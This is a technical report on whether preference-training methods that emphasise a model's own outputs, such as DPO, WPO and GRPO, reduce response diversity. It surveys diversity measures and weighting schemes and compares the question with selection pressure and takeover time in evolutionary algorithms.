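# Loss of response diversity when preference training emphasizes a model's own outputs

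## Preference training and how response diversity is measured

In preference training, developers adjust a language model toward responses that people, or another model standing in for people, prefer. It usually comes after pretraining on a very large body of text and fine-tuning on example answers. ChatGPT and Claude both went through some version of it. Preference training makes answers more useful, but researchers have repeatedly found that it also makes them more alike.

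In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly released model from Meta, ten thousand times to describe a random person by first name, city of birth and occupation. The first name was "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced fewer different first names than Llama, about 255 across ten thousand people. Making Llama's sampling more random did not help, because the quality of the output fell sharply. A random person has no correct first name, so the skew has no obvious benefit.

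Many preference-training methods train a model on responses it generated itself, or give extra weight to responses to which it already assigns high probability. This report calls both practices on-policy emphasis. The question is whether this emphasis narrows the range of answers a model gives, or whether the narrowing comes from the training objective or the data, which could cause it even without on-policy emphasis. Evolutionary computation, which searches for solutions by selecting and varying a population of candidates, has long dealt with a similar problem, in which a population that keeps copying its current best members can become uniform before it has found a very good solution.

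### From preferences to a training objective

A language model takes a prompt $x$ and produces a response $y$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. The probability of the whole response, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the product of its token probabilities, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The model, viewed as a distribution over responses, is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

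The raw material of training is the preference pair. A labeler sees two responses to one prompt and marks one as preferred ($y_w$) and the other as dispreferred ($y_l$). To turn such choices into numbers, most methods, among them the one that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)$$

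Here $r^*$ is a hidden score for how good a response is, $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. This probability depends only on the gap. With a gap of zero, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it 88%.

Nobody observes $r^*$, so developers train a reward model $r_\phi$ to estimate it. This is usually a language model with weights $\phi$ and a single number as its output, and training minimizes

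$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other. Note that the score belongs to one response taken alone. How many similar responses the policy already produces does not enter into it.

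Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the policy to earn a high score without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) from which preference training starts, and $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty as a way to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate and to preserve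 variety, though it may not preserve variety well.

Their own contribution, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without the separate reward model. The penalized objective has an exact solution, which lets one rewrite the reward as $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

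$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$h(y_w)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far training has raised the probability of the preferred response above its probability in the reference model, and $h(y_l)$ does the same for the dispreferred response. Pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on the weights. Because the loss depends only on the difference between $h(y_w)$ and $h(y_l)$, both probabilities can fall as long as the dispreferred one falls faster. The loss does not specify which other responses gain the lost probability.

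This setup is still standard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, derives DPO from the same reward loss and penalized objective.

### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are *on-policy* when the current policy generated the responses, and *off-policy* when the responses come from other models, from people or from a much older checkpoint. The RLHF objective requires on-policy data because it averages over responses from $\pi_\theta$. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which much RLHF work uses, therefore samples from the policy throughout training. The DPO loss averages over a dataset that can come from any source.

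Lanchantin and colleagues equate "offline" training, on pairs collected beforehand, with off-policy, and "online" training, on pairs generated at every step, with on-policy. This common shorthand ignores how much offline datasets differ in how closely they match the current policy. In the recipe that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the pairs come from the reference model, which is also the policy's starting point, so the offline dataset is exactly on-policy at the first step. A thousand updates later, the same pairs come from an earlier version of the policy. A public dataset from an unrelated model is off-policy from the start, so Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch. Regenerating the pairs every few hundred steps falls between offline and online training.

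Preference data is more or less on-policy depending on how closely the distribution that produced the responses matches the current policy. The worry about highly on-policy data is that when a policy's answers become less varied, so does the data for its next update.

### Within one prompt and across prompts

Response diversity here means how much repeated responses to the same prompt differ in wording, meaning or the position they take. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, distinguish it from diversity across prompts. To measure diversity within a prompt, they sample 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, score each set of 16, and average the 500 scores. To measure diversity across prompts, they take one response per prompt and score all 500 as a single set.

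Responses can be diverse within a prompt but not across prompts, or the reverse. A chatbot that picked at random from sixteen stock replies, whatever the question, would give varied responses to each prompt but draw on the same few for all of them. A model with one fixed, fitting answer for each question would show the opposite pattern. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) makes the first point, that variety for each test prompt does not guarantee variety over the whole test set. The Astrid result concerns a single prompt.

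A *diversity loss* is a fall in response diversity between two checkpoints under the same sampling settings. The settings must match because temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution each token is drawn from, also affects diversity. Kirk and colleagues sample at temperature 1, while *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses 0.6 and also excludes the least likely tokens. Each study can compare its own checkpoints, but comparing scores between the two studies is not very informative.

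### Measures of wording, meaning and position

The oldest measures are lexical. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and the distinct-n score is the number of different n-grams in a set of responses divided by the total number. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so recent studies adjust for length. With $U$ different n-grams among $T$ in total and a vocabulary of size $V$, Karouzos and colleagues compute

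$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

where the denominator is the number of different n-grams one would expect from $T$ random draws.

Semantic measures start from embeddings, vectors that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar meanings lie close together. For $K$ responses with embeddings $\mathbf{e}_1,\dots,\mathbf{e}_K$, the mean embedding distance is

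$$D = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big[1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)\big]$$

This score is an average over all $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs of responses, and it is near 0 when all the responses mean about the same thing. Its drawback is that it rises more slowly as the number of distinct answers grows. In a large sample split evenly among unrelated answers, going from two answers to four raises the score from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from four to eight raises it only to 0.875.

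Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrow a remedy from ecology, where the "effective number of species" in a habitat is the exponential of the entropy of their shares. They build a table $\mathbf{K}$ of the similarities between all pairs of $n$ responses, take the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\mathbf{K}/n$, and compute

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

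The eigenvalues sum to one and take the place of the species' shares. The score is 1 if all responses are identical and $n$ if no two have anything in common. It doubles when the number of equally common, unrelated answers doubles, so it can be read as the effective number of distinct responses. However, the score is only as reliable as the similarity function it uses. Karouzos and colleagues compute it from the same embeddings as their mean distance, and they warn that agreement between the two is therefore not independent confirmation.

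Embeddings can place "close the street" and "do not close the street" near each other because they share a topic. Contradiction-based measures address this with a classifier that labels whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) counts a contradiction as +1, a neutral pair as 0 and an entailment as −1. Karouzos and colleagues shift the scale so that 0 means the responses all entail one another and anything above 1 means they contradict each other on balance. The score cannot distinguish several real positions from incoherence, since either can produce a high value.

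An invented example shows how much the results of these measures can differ. Suppose a model is asked sixteen times when a town should close its high street to cars. In one set, all sixteen replies recommend weekends in different words, such as "Close it on Saturdays and Sundays", "Shut out cars every single weekend" and "Ban traffic there at weekends only". Each reply has six words and so five word pairs, making eighty pairs in all. Suppose 72 of these are distinct, and any two replies have a cosine similarity of 0.95. In the other set, the model gives four incompatible answers (always, never, at weekends, in summer), repeating each four times in the same six-word sentence. The example treats different answers as having a similarity of zero, which is rare for real embeddings of replies to one question.

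| Measure | Sixteen paraphrases of one answer | Four answers, each repeated four times |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word pairs | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Vendi score | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Contradiction score (0 = all agree) | 0 | 1.6 |

By wording the first set is far more diverse. By meaning it holds little more than one answer.

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked crowdworkers to write sets of replies with either high or low diversity of content, and to vary the wording in both cases. Human raters could tell the two kinds of set apart, but the lexical measure distinct-n did not separate them. Embedding-based measures did better than distinct-n but still fell well short of the raters. Diversity of wording and diversity of content can also diverge in trained models. On creative-writing prompts,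 Karouzos and colleagues found that one model's lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over training while its mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a study that measured only wording would have reported a gain in diversity.

Newer diversity measures still depend on the tool used to compute them. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) use a language model to score how surprising each response remains given the others as context. Random noise stays surprising however many other responses the model is given, so they multiply the score by a plausibility term. Even with this term, GPT-2 rated an artificial set of coherent responses with several distinct answers above a scrambled set, while the stronger Qwen2.5-3B ranked the same two sets in the opposite order.

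For tasks with checkable answers there is also pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. *PythonSaga* (2024) gives the usual estimate, from $n$ samples per problem of which $c$ are correct:

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With 2 correct answers in 16, pass@4 is 0.45. The shortcut $1-(1-2/16)^4$ gives 0.41, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that it consistently underestimates pass@k.

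Pass@k measures diversity only indirectly. A model that always solves the same half of the problems and always fails the rest has a pass@16 of 50%, while a model with a 50% chance on every attempt at every problem has a pass@16 of almost 100%, even though both are right half the time. But a model that gives the same correct answer on every attempt at a problem also scores 100%.

### Wrong answers and acceptable ones

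Among these scores, only pass@k and the plausibility term of Khoriaty and colleagues account for response quality. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, observe that random tokens are maximally diverse and useless. Some loss of diversity is therefore an intended result of training. Suppose a policy answers an arithmetic question sixteen times, eight times correctly and eight times with different wrong numbers, and after training gives the correct number every time. The count of distinct answers drops from nine to one, but only wrong answers have disappeared. The persona case is different because the names that Astrid displaces were just as acceptable.

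Shypula and colleagues propose measuring effective semantic diversity, which is the number of distinct valid responses divided by the number of samples. They test it mainly on short programs. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something on every test input, and two programs count as the same if their outputs match on every input. Preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity than their base models because they produced many more valid programs, even though those valid programs, taken alone, were less varied. Effective diversity matters to a user who wants as many usable programs as possible from a hundred samples, but the variety among valid programs is more relevant to whether training narrows a model's range.

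(Their pairwise version of the measure needs care. It treats a valid and an invalid program as a differing pair, so eight failures plus eight copies of one working program score 0.53 out of 1, with a single usable answer in the set.)

Karouzos and colleagues separate the two effects more directly by computing embedding distance over all sixteen responses and again over only the correct ones. The part of the fall in diversity that persists among correct responses is real narrowing. It made up 83% of the fall on IFEval, a test of following explicit formatting instructions, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Whether diversity collapse is harmful or only quality control can therefore depend on the task.

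The goal is therefore to measure diversity among acceptable answers, which is easiest where it matters least, as in programming, where a test suite can settle whether a program works. Stories are harder to judge, and Shypula and colleagues had to ask another language model to grade their quality. Contested moral or political questions are harder still. Human raters also struggle to separate quality from diversity. Tevet and Berant found that raters marked varied but poor sets as lacking diversity until told to set quality aside. A judge with narrow tastes will grade good but unusual answers as bad, and their loss will then be mistaken for the removal of bad answers.

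## How preference methods give more weight to a model's own outputs

Preference methods can emphasize a model's own (on-policy) outputs through sampling or weighting. Sampling takes a lot of compute because the developer must generate and score new responses throughout training, and many methods in use try to reduce this compute.

### Sampling from the policy

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the variants of DPO on a single scale. They train one copy of a model, generate responses with another, and copy the trained weights into the generator every $s$ updates.

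| Variant | When the generator receives the latest weights |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Never ($s=\infty$) |
| Iterative DPO | After each round of training on the whole dataset |
| Semi-online DPO | Every $s$ updates (5, 10 or 100 in their experiments) |
| Online DPO | After every update ($s=1$) |

In the chat experiments, one pass through the prompts took 32 updates. Iterative DPO would refresh the generator once per pass, and semi-online DPO with $s=5$ about six times. Refreshing every five or ten updates gave scores close to those of fully online training and well above those of offline DPO.

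Both responses in each pair come from the generator. For chat prompts, a reward model scores several responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones form the pair. For mathematics problems, the pair is a random correct answer and a random wrong one. If the sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, training skips the prompt. Even a good answer cannot become the preferred response if the generator never samples it.

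Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed in some runs and updated it along with the generator in others. This choice could affect diversity because an updated reference model ties the policy only to a recent copy of itself, not to the starting checkpoint. Many small losses of variety could then add up without the penalty for diverging from the reference model ever becoming large.

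Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, does without pairs. It samples a group of $N$ responses to a prompt, scores each one, and subtracts the group's average score:

$$A(y_i) = r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x,y_j)$$

Training raises the probability of responses whose advantage $A$ is positive and lowers the probability of those whose advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of $A$. Suppose two of eight answers to a problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero.

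The emphasis on likely responses comes entirely from which responses enter the group, since nothing in this formula favours them. An answer with a probability of one half appears about four times in a group of eight, while one with a probability of one in a thousand appears in less than 1% of groups. Training cannot directly reinforce a good answer that is not in the group.

### Weighting a fixed dataset

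Training on a fixed dataset uses every response on every pass, including those the current policy would rarely produce. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to get the benefits of on-policy training from such a dataset by changing how much each pair counts. Their method, weighted preference optimization (WPO), starts from an imagined procedure in which the current policy writes two responses to a prompt drawn at random from the dataset. The procedure keeps the pair, with its preference label, if the dataset contains that exact pair, and discards it otherwise. It repeats these steps indefinitely and trains the policy with DPO on the pairs that remain.

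Nobody could run this procedure, because a policy would almost never reproduce two stored responses word for word. But the result is easy to calculate. For a given prompt, each stored pair would turn up in proportion to the product of its two probabilities, $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. One can therefore skip the sampling and multiply each pair's DPO loss by that product:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad w(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

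The weights change as the policy changes, but the gradient calculation treats them as constants. Otherwise training could reduce the loss simply by making difficult pairs unlikely.

The probability of a whole response is too small to use directly. A response of 200 tokens with an average token log-probability of −0.5 has a probability of $e^{-100}$, or about $4\times10^{-44}$. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace it with the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For a response of $n$ tokens, where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given the prompt and the tokens before it, the weight is

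$$w(x,y)=\sqrt[n]{p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n}$$

If both responses in a pair have an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, each has a weight of about 0.61, and the pair has a weight of 0.37. If both average −1.5, the pair's weight is 0.05. The more likely pair therefore counts about seven times as much. Without length normalization, and with 200 tokens in each response, it would count more than $10^{173}$ times as much, and the other pair would have almost no effect on training.

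Length normalization leaves a problem with open-ended prompts. When a policy writes a story, many next words are plausible and each has a low probability, so even a story that the policy wrote itself receives a low weight. Zhou and colleagues correct for this at each token. *Greedy alignment* divides the token's probability by that of the likeliest token at the same position. *Sampled alignment*, their default, divides it by the average probability of a token drawn at random from the policy:

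$$w(x,y)=\sqrt[n]{\frac{p_1}{q_1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{q_2}\cdots\frac{p_n}{q_n}}, \qquad q_t=\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v \mid x,y_{<t})^2$$

Here $q_t$ is that average at position $t$, and the sum is over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose there are three possible next tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The squares of these probabilities add up to 0.38. A response that continues with the 0.3 token gets a factor of 0.3 at this position without alignment, 0.6 with greedy alignment and 0.79 with sampled alignment. The most likely token gets 1.32 with sampled alignment, so a weight can exceed 1.

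Alignment probably helps diversity across prompts, since without it training would concentrate on prompts that have one obvious answer. But among responses to the same prompt, the more likely ones still get more weight.

### What WPO improved, and what nobody measured

Zhou and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 63,000 preference pairs with responses from GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4-turbo. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers and averaged over five runs. For each prompt, the mixed data had five responses from the starting checkpoint and one from GPT-4-turbo.

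| Data | Starting model | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | Mistral 7B | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| Off-policy | Llama 3 8B | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| Mixed | Mistral 7B | 37.9 | 42.0 |
| Mixed | Llama 3 8B | 44.2 | 45.8 |

On Mistral, alignment produced more than half of the off-policy gain. WPO scored 22.0 without alignment and 23.0 with greedy alignment. WPO was also more stable than DPO. Its scores held steady over five passes through the data, while DPO's fell sharply after the second. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, however, WPO averaged 0.2 to 1.4 points below DPO in all four settings.

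The gain from switching from off-policy to mixed data is much larger than the gain from weighting, but it is hard to interpret because the mixed pairs also added responses from a stronger outside model, GPT-4-turbo, and new labels from that model. When Zhou and colleagues compared on-policy, off-policy and mixed data using WPO, mixed data performed best for both Llama 3 and Mistral. On-policy data beat off-policy data for Llama 3 but did slightly worse for Mistral, which they attribute to the lower quality of Mistral's own samples.

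Neither the WPO paper nor its appendix measures response diversity, and no later study of WPO appears to either. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained several models with WPO but evaluated them by win rate at a temperature of 0.01, where a model gives almost the same answer every time. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, applied WPO to speech synthesis and measured word errors, similarity to the speaker's voice and predicted sound quality. It is therefore unknown whether WPO narrows a model's answers more than DPO does, and for now one can only reason from how the weights work.

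### Weighting by the preferred or the dispreferred response

WPO's weight has two factors, which could affect diversity differently. One gives more weight to pairs whose preferred response is already likely under the policy, which reinforces what the policy tends to do. The other gives more weight to pairs whose dispreferred response is likely, which focuses training on the policy's common mistakes.

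Zhou and colleagues tested each factor alone. Weighting only by the dispreferred response worked about as well as full WPO. Weighting only by the preferred response was consistently worse than full WPO, and in most settings worse than plain DPO. The preferred-response factor, which most obviously threatens diversity, therefore contributes little to WPO's performance, and a developer could probably drop it without losing much performance.

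The other factor may even counteract narrowing. At a point in the text that only the dispreferred response reaches, training lowers the probability of one token and raises none directly. Suppose three tokens are possible there, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. One gradient step of size 1 against the 10% token, taken on the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities, changes them to 83%, 14% and 2%. Most of the freed probability goes to the token that was already most likely. The same step against the 70% token gives 59%, 28% and 13%, a flatter distribution. Weighting by the dispreferred response shifts training toward steps against likely tokens, which flatten the distribution.

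This arithmetic covers only a single step, and in a real network the scores do not move independently. But there is evidence that plain DPO can concentrate probability as the first step does. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a run with Pythia-410M, a small open model, in which the preferred and dispreferred responses both became less likely while probability shifted to outputs that were already likely.

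Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the preferred response matters most, which seems to contradict the WPO ablation. They sorted responses to UltraFeedback prompts into five quality levels by reward-model score. When the dispreferred response always came from the lowest level, improving the preferred response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred response was always the best one, the win rate varied only between 33.6% and 36.5% as the quality of the dispreferred response changed.

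The two results are compatible because Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the responses, while Zhou and colleagues weighted pairs by their likelihood under the policy. Pan and colleagues also found that mixing in 10% of pairs with on-policy dispreferred responses raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, and from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. This fits the finding that on-policy data is most useful for dispreferred responses.

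They also analysed a version of online DPO in which the preferred responses are fixed and come from an outside source, while the current policy generates the dispreferred ones. When $\beta$ is small, its gradient is approximately that of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses, plus a KL penalty. In an experiment, the two methods scored 37.6% and 35.8%. If the approximation holds, the variety of the trained model's answers depends largely on the variety of the outside responses, even though the model itself generates half of the training data.

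### The missing ratio

Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO's weight is not a proper correction for off-policy data. Call the distribution that produced the data $\mu$. The standard way to turn an average over such data into an average over the current policy's responses is importance weighting:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\,\ell(y)\right]$$

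Here $\ell$ is any loss, and the weight for a pair is the product of the two responses' ratios. WPO's weight omits the denominator, so it is correct up to a constant only if $\mu$ gave every response the same probability, which no useful language model does.

The error occurs when the imagined procedure looks up a pair in the dataset. The lookup checks only whether the pair is present, but the loss counts every occurrence. Exact repeats of long responses are rare, but near-repeats of common answers are not. Common answers therefore count more in the loss, both because the dataset contains more of them and because each has a larger weight.

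Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, to which the policy gives probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the policy has just generated the data itself. The data are already exactly on-policy, with four A's for every B, so the correct ratio is 1 for every response. Multiplying by the current probability instead changes 4 to 1 into 16 to 1. The effect on pairs is as follows:

| Pair | Share of the data | Weight from raw probabilities | Share of the total weight |
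|---|---|---|---|
| Two A responses | 64% | 0.64 | 88.6% |
| One A and one B | 32% | 0.16 | 11.1% |
| Two B responses | 4% | 0.04 | 0.3% |

The weighting squares the policy's probabilities, as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would here. Pairs of two B responses lose the most weight. If A and B are kinds of answer that can each be worded many ways, those are the pairs the model could use to learn what makes one B answer better than another.

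Length normalization removes most of this effect from long responses. If one 100-token response is four times as likely as another of the same length, the ratio of their weights is only $4^{1/100}$, or about 1.01, so weighting changes the 4 to 1 ratio to only 4.06 to 1. Normalization has no effect on a one-token answer, such as a short first name. Sampled alignment doesn't change the ratio in that case either, because it divides both probabilities by the same number. The weights of A and B become 1.18 and 0.29, and their ratio is still 4.

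For long responses, the remaining emphasis is on predictable wording. Before alignment, a response with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token has 2.7 times the weight of one that averages −1.5. If the common answer is also more predictable by that margin, a 4 to 1 ratio in its favor becomes 11 to 1. Alignment reduces the difference in weight when the less predictable response has more points where many words would fit, but not when it repeatedly uses unusual words where an obvious one was available.

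Ackermann and colleagues note that the normalized and aligned weights have the same basic flaw, since none of them involves $\mu$. They still call WPO's weight a reasonable heuristic and describe its improvement over DPO as consistent. In their table, however, WPO does better than DPO in three of six settings and worse in the other three.

The proper ratio is also hard to use in practice. Computing it requires the probability that the data-collecting model assigned to each response, which outside developers generally cannot obtain for GPT-4 responses such as those in UltraFeedback. The ratio also varies enormously between long responses. Ackermann and colleagues, who use it to retrain a reward model, raise it to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which alone turns a ratio of one million into 1.014. Length normalization has a similar effect, equivalent to a power of 0.005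 for a 200-token response. Both methods therefore use much milder weights than their derivations require.

### Newer weighting schemes

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) multiply each pair's DPO loss by the ratio of both responses' probability under the current policy to their probability under the reference model. They cap this weight so that a few pairs don't dominate. At the start, the policy equals the reference model and every weight is 1, so common answers gain no extra advantage. As training proceeds, the policy gives most of the stored responses less probability, so their weights shrink and the updates get smaller, similar to stopping training early. This might preserve diversity by limiting how far the policy moves, but the main results are win rates and KL divergence, which don't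 measure diversity.

A preference for likely responses is not the only way to use the policy's probabilities. Vu and colleagues compute a score $s$ that compares the average token probability of a training target with that of the policy's own response, capped at 1, and weight the pair by $4s(1-s)$. The weight is greatest at $s=0.5$. It falls to zero both for targets that are extremely unlikely and for targets at least as likely as the policy's own output, where WPO's weight would be large. They use this scheme to train speech models on expert recordings, from which a model presumably has most to learn when they are unfamiliar but still within reach. (WPO itself did not help much in their comparison. With real recordings as the preferred responses and $\beta=0.1$, it had a word error rate of 4.81%, against 4.59% for DPO and 3.87% for the model before training.)

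Several methods from 2026 weight individual tokens. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ranks the tokens in a batch by their probability under the current policy and compares the preferred and dispreferred responses position by position. Where the dispreferred token ranks far above the preferred one, it treats this as a suspected labeling error, and the weights are meant to suppress such errors. This could reduce diversity, because a correct label from a person with unusual tastes may produce the same pattern as a mistake.

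*OptProver* (2026), a system for formal theorem proving, instead gives less weight to tokens that are unlikely under the reference model. Because the reference model stays fixed during training, this favours familiar text without the feedback loop that arises when the weights depend on the policy being trained. *GAW-PO* (2026) applies weights between 0 and 1 to the tokens of the dispreferred response only, so that training does not penalize every word of a response for a fault in part of it.

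Group-based methods face the same weighting problem when they reuse responses from a slightly older policy. GRPO usually corrects for this with each token's own ratio of new to old probability. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that an unbiased correction needs the product of the ratios for all tokens up to that point. These products can become extreme, so other methods limit them. GSPO, a relative of GRPO, takes the geometric mean of the token ratios (*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). This is WPO's length normalization applied to a ratio. *GIPO* (2026) uses a smooth bell-shaped weight that shrinks as the ratio moves away from 1 in either direction.

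The choice of weight also affects which good responses the model keeps learning from. In *ReSPO* (2026), long responses were more likely to have lost probability since the policy generated them, because small declines add up over many tokens. A weight that falls quickly as the ratio falls therefore discards many long, successful responses. ReSPO's weight keeps more of them. Over the first 512 updates, the average length of successful responses rose by 43% with ReSPO and by 10% with VESPO, the method it was compared against.

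A model's own outputs can also serve as examples to avoid. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) adds a penalty to DPO on the answer that the reference model gives when it always picks the most likely token. The penalty applies only while the policy assigns a lower probability to the preferred response than to the dispreferred one. The method improved AlpacaEval 2 win rates by a relative 5% or so on two models. Because it pushes the policy away from its starting model's default answer, it might also make responses more varied, at least on prompts where that answer had most of the probability.

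## Selection pressure, chance loss and niching in evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm also builds each round of candidates from its own earlier output, and researchers have calculated how quickly this makes a population uniform. Some diversity is lost through selection and some through chance in sampling. Niching methods can counteract both losses, but only if the algorithm has a suitable measure of how similar candidates are.

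### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, such as timetables or antenna designs, usually encoded as strings of bits or numbers. A fitness function scores each candidate. In *Evolutionary Computing*, Eiben and Schoenauer describe a loop that the method's many versions share. The algorithm selects parents, usually giving candidates with better scores a higher chance. It then makes offspring by changing one parent at random (mutation) or combining two parents (crossover). It scores the offspring and chooses which candidates form the next population. Each pass through the loop is called a generation.

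Selection reduces diversity, while mutation and crossover increase it. With too much mutation the search becomes a random walk, and with too little the population gathers in one small region. Eiben and Schoenauer point out that an algorithm with such a clustered population still has to score every candidate but no longer benefits from having many of them.

### How fast selection makes a population uniform

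Selection pressure is how strongly an algorithm favors better-scoring candidates when it forms the next population. In tournament selection, the most widely used method, the algorithm draws $s$ candidates at random, copies the best of them into the next population, and repeats this until the population is full. The pressure is zero at $s=1$ and increases with $s$.

One measure of pressure is the selection intensity, which is the rise in the average score from one round of selection, in units of the standard deviation of the scores:

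$$I = \frac{\bar f_{\text{after}} - \bar f_{\text{before}}}{\mathrm{SD}_{\text{before}}}$$

Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, predict the selection pressure of a tournament from order statistics, the theory of the largest and smallest values in a random sample. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of two random candidates averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight averages 1.42.

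Takeover time measures the effect over many generations. Rudolph defines it as the expected number of rounds of selection until a population that began with one copy of its best member contains nothing else. Goldberg and Deb (1991) introduced the idea in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, and their calculation for tournaments is short. Let $Q_t$ be the share of the population that is not the best candidate at generation $t$. A tournament produces another such candidate only if all $s$ contestants come from this share, so

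$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t^{\,s} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad Q_t = Q_0^{\,s^t}$$

In a population of $n$, $Q$ starts at $1-1/n$. Setting it to $1/n$ at the end, when only one other candidate remains, gives approximately

$$t^* = \frac{\ln n + \ln(\ln n)}{\ln s}$$

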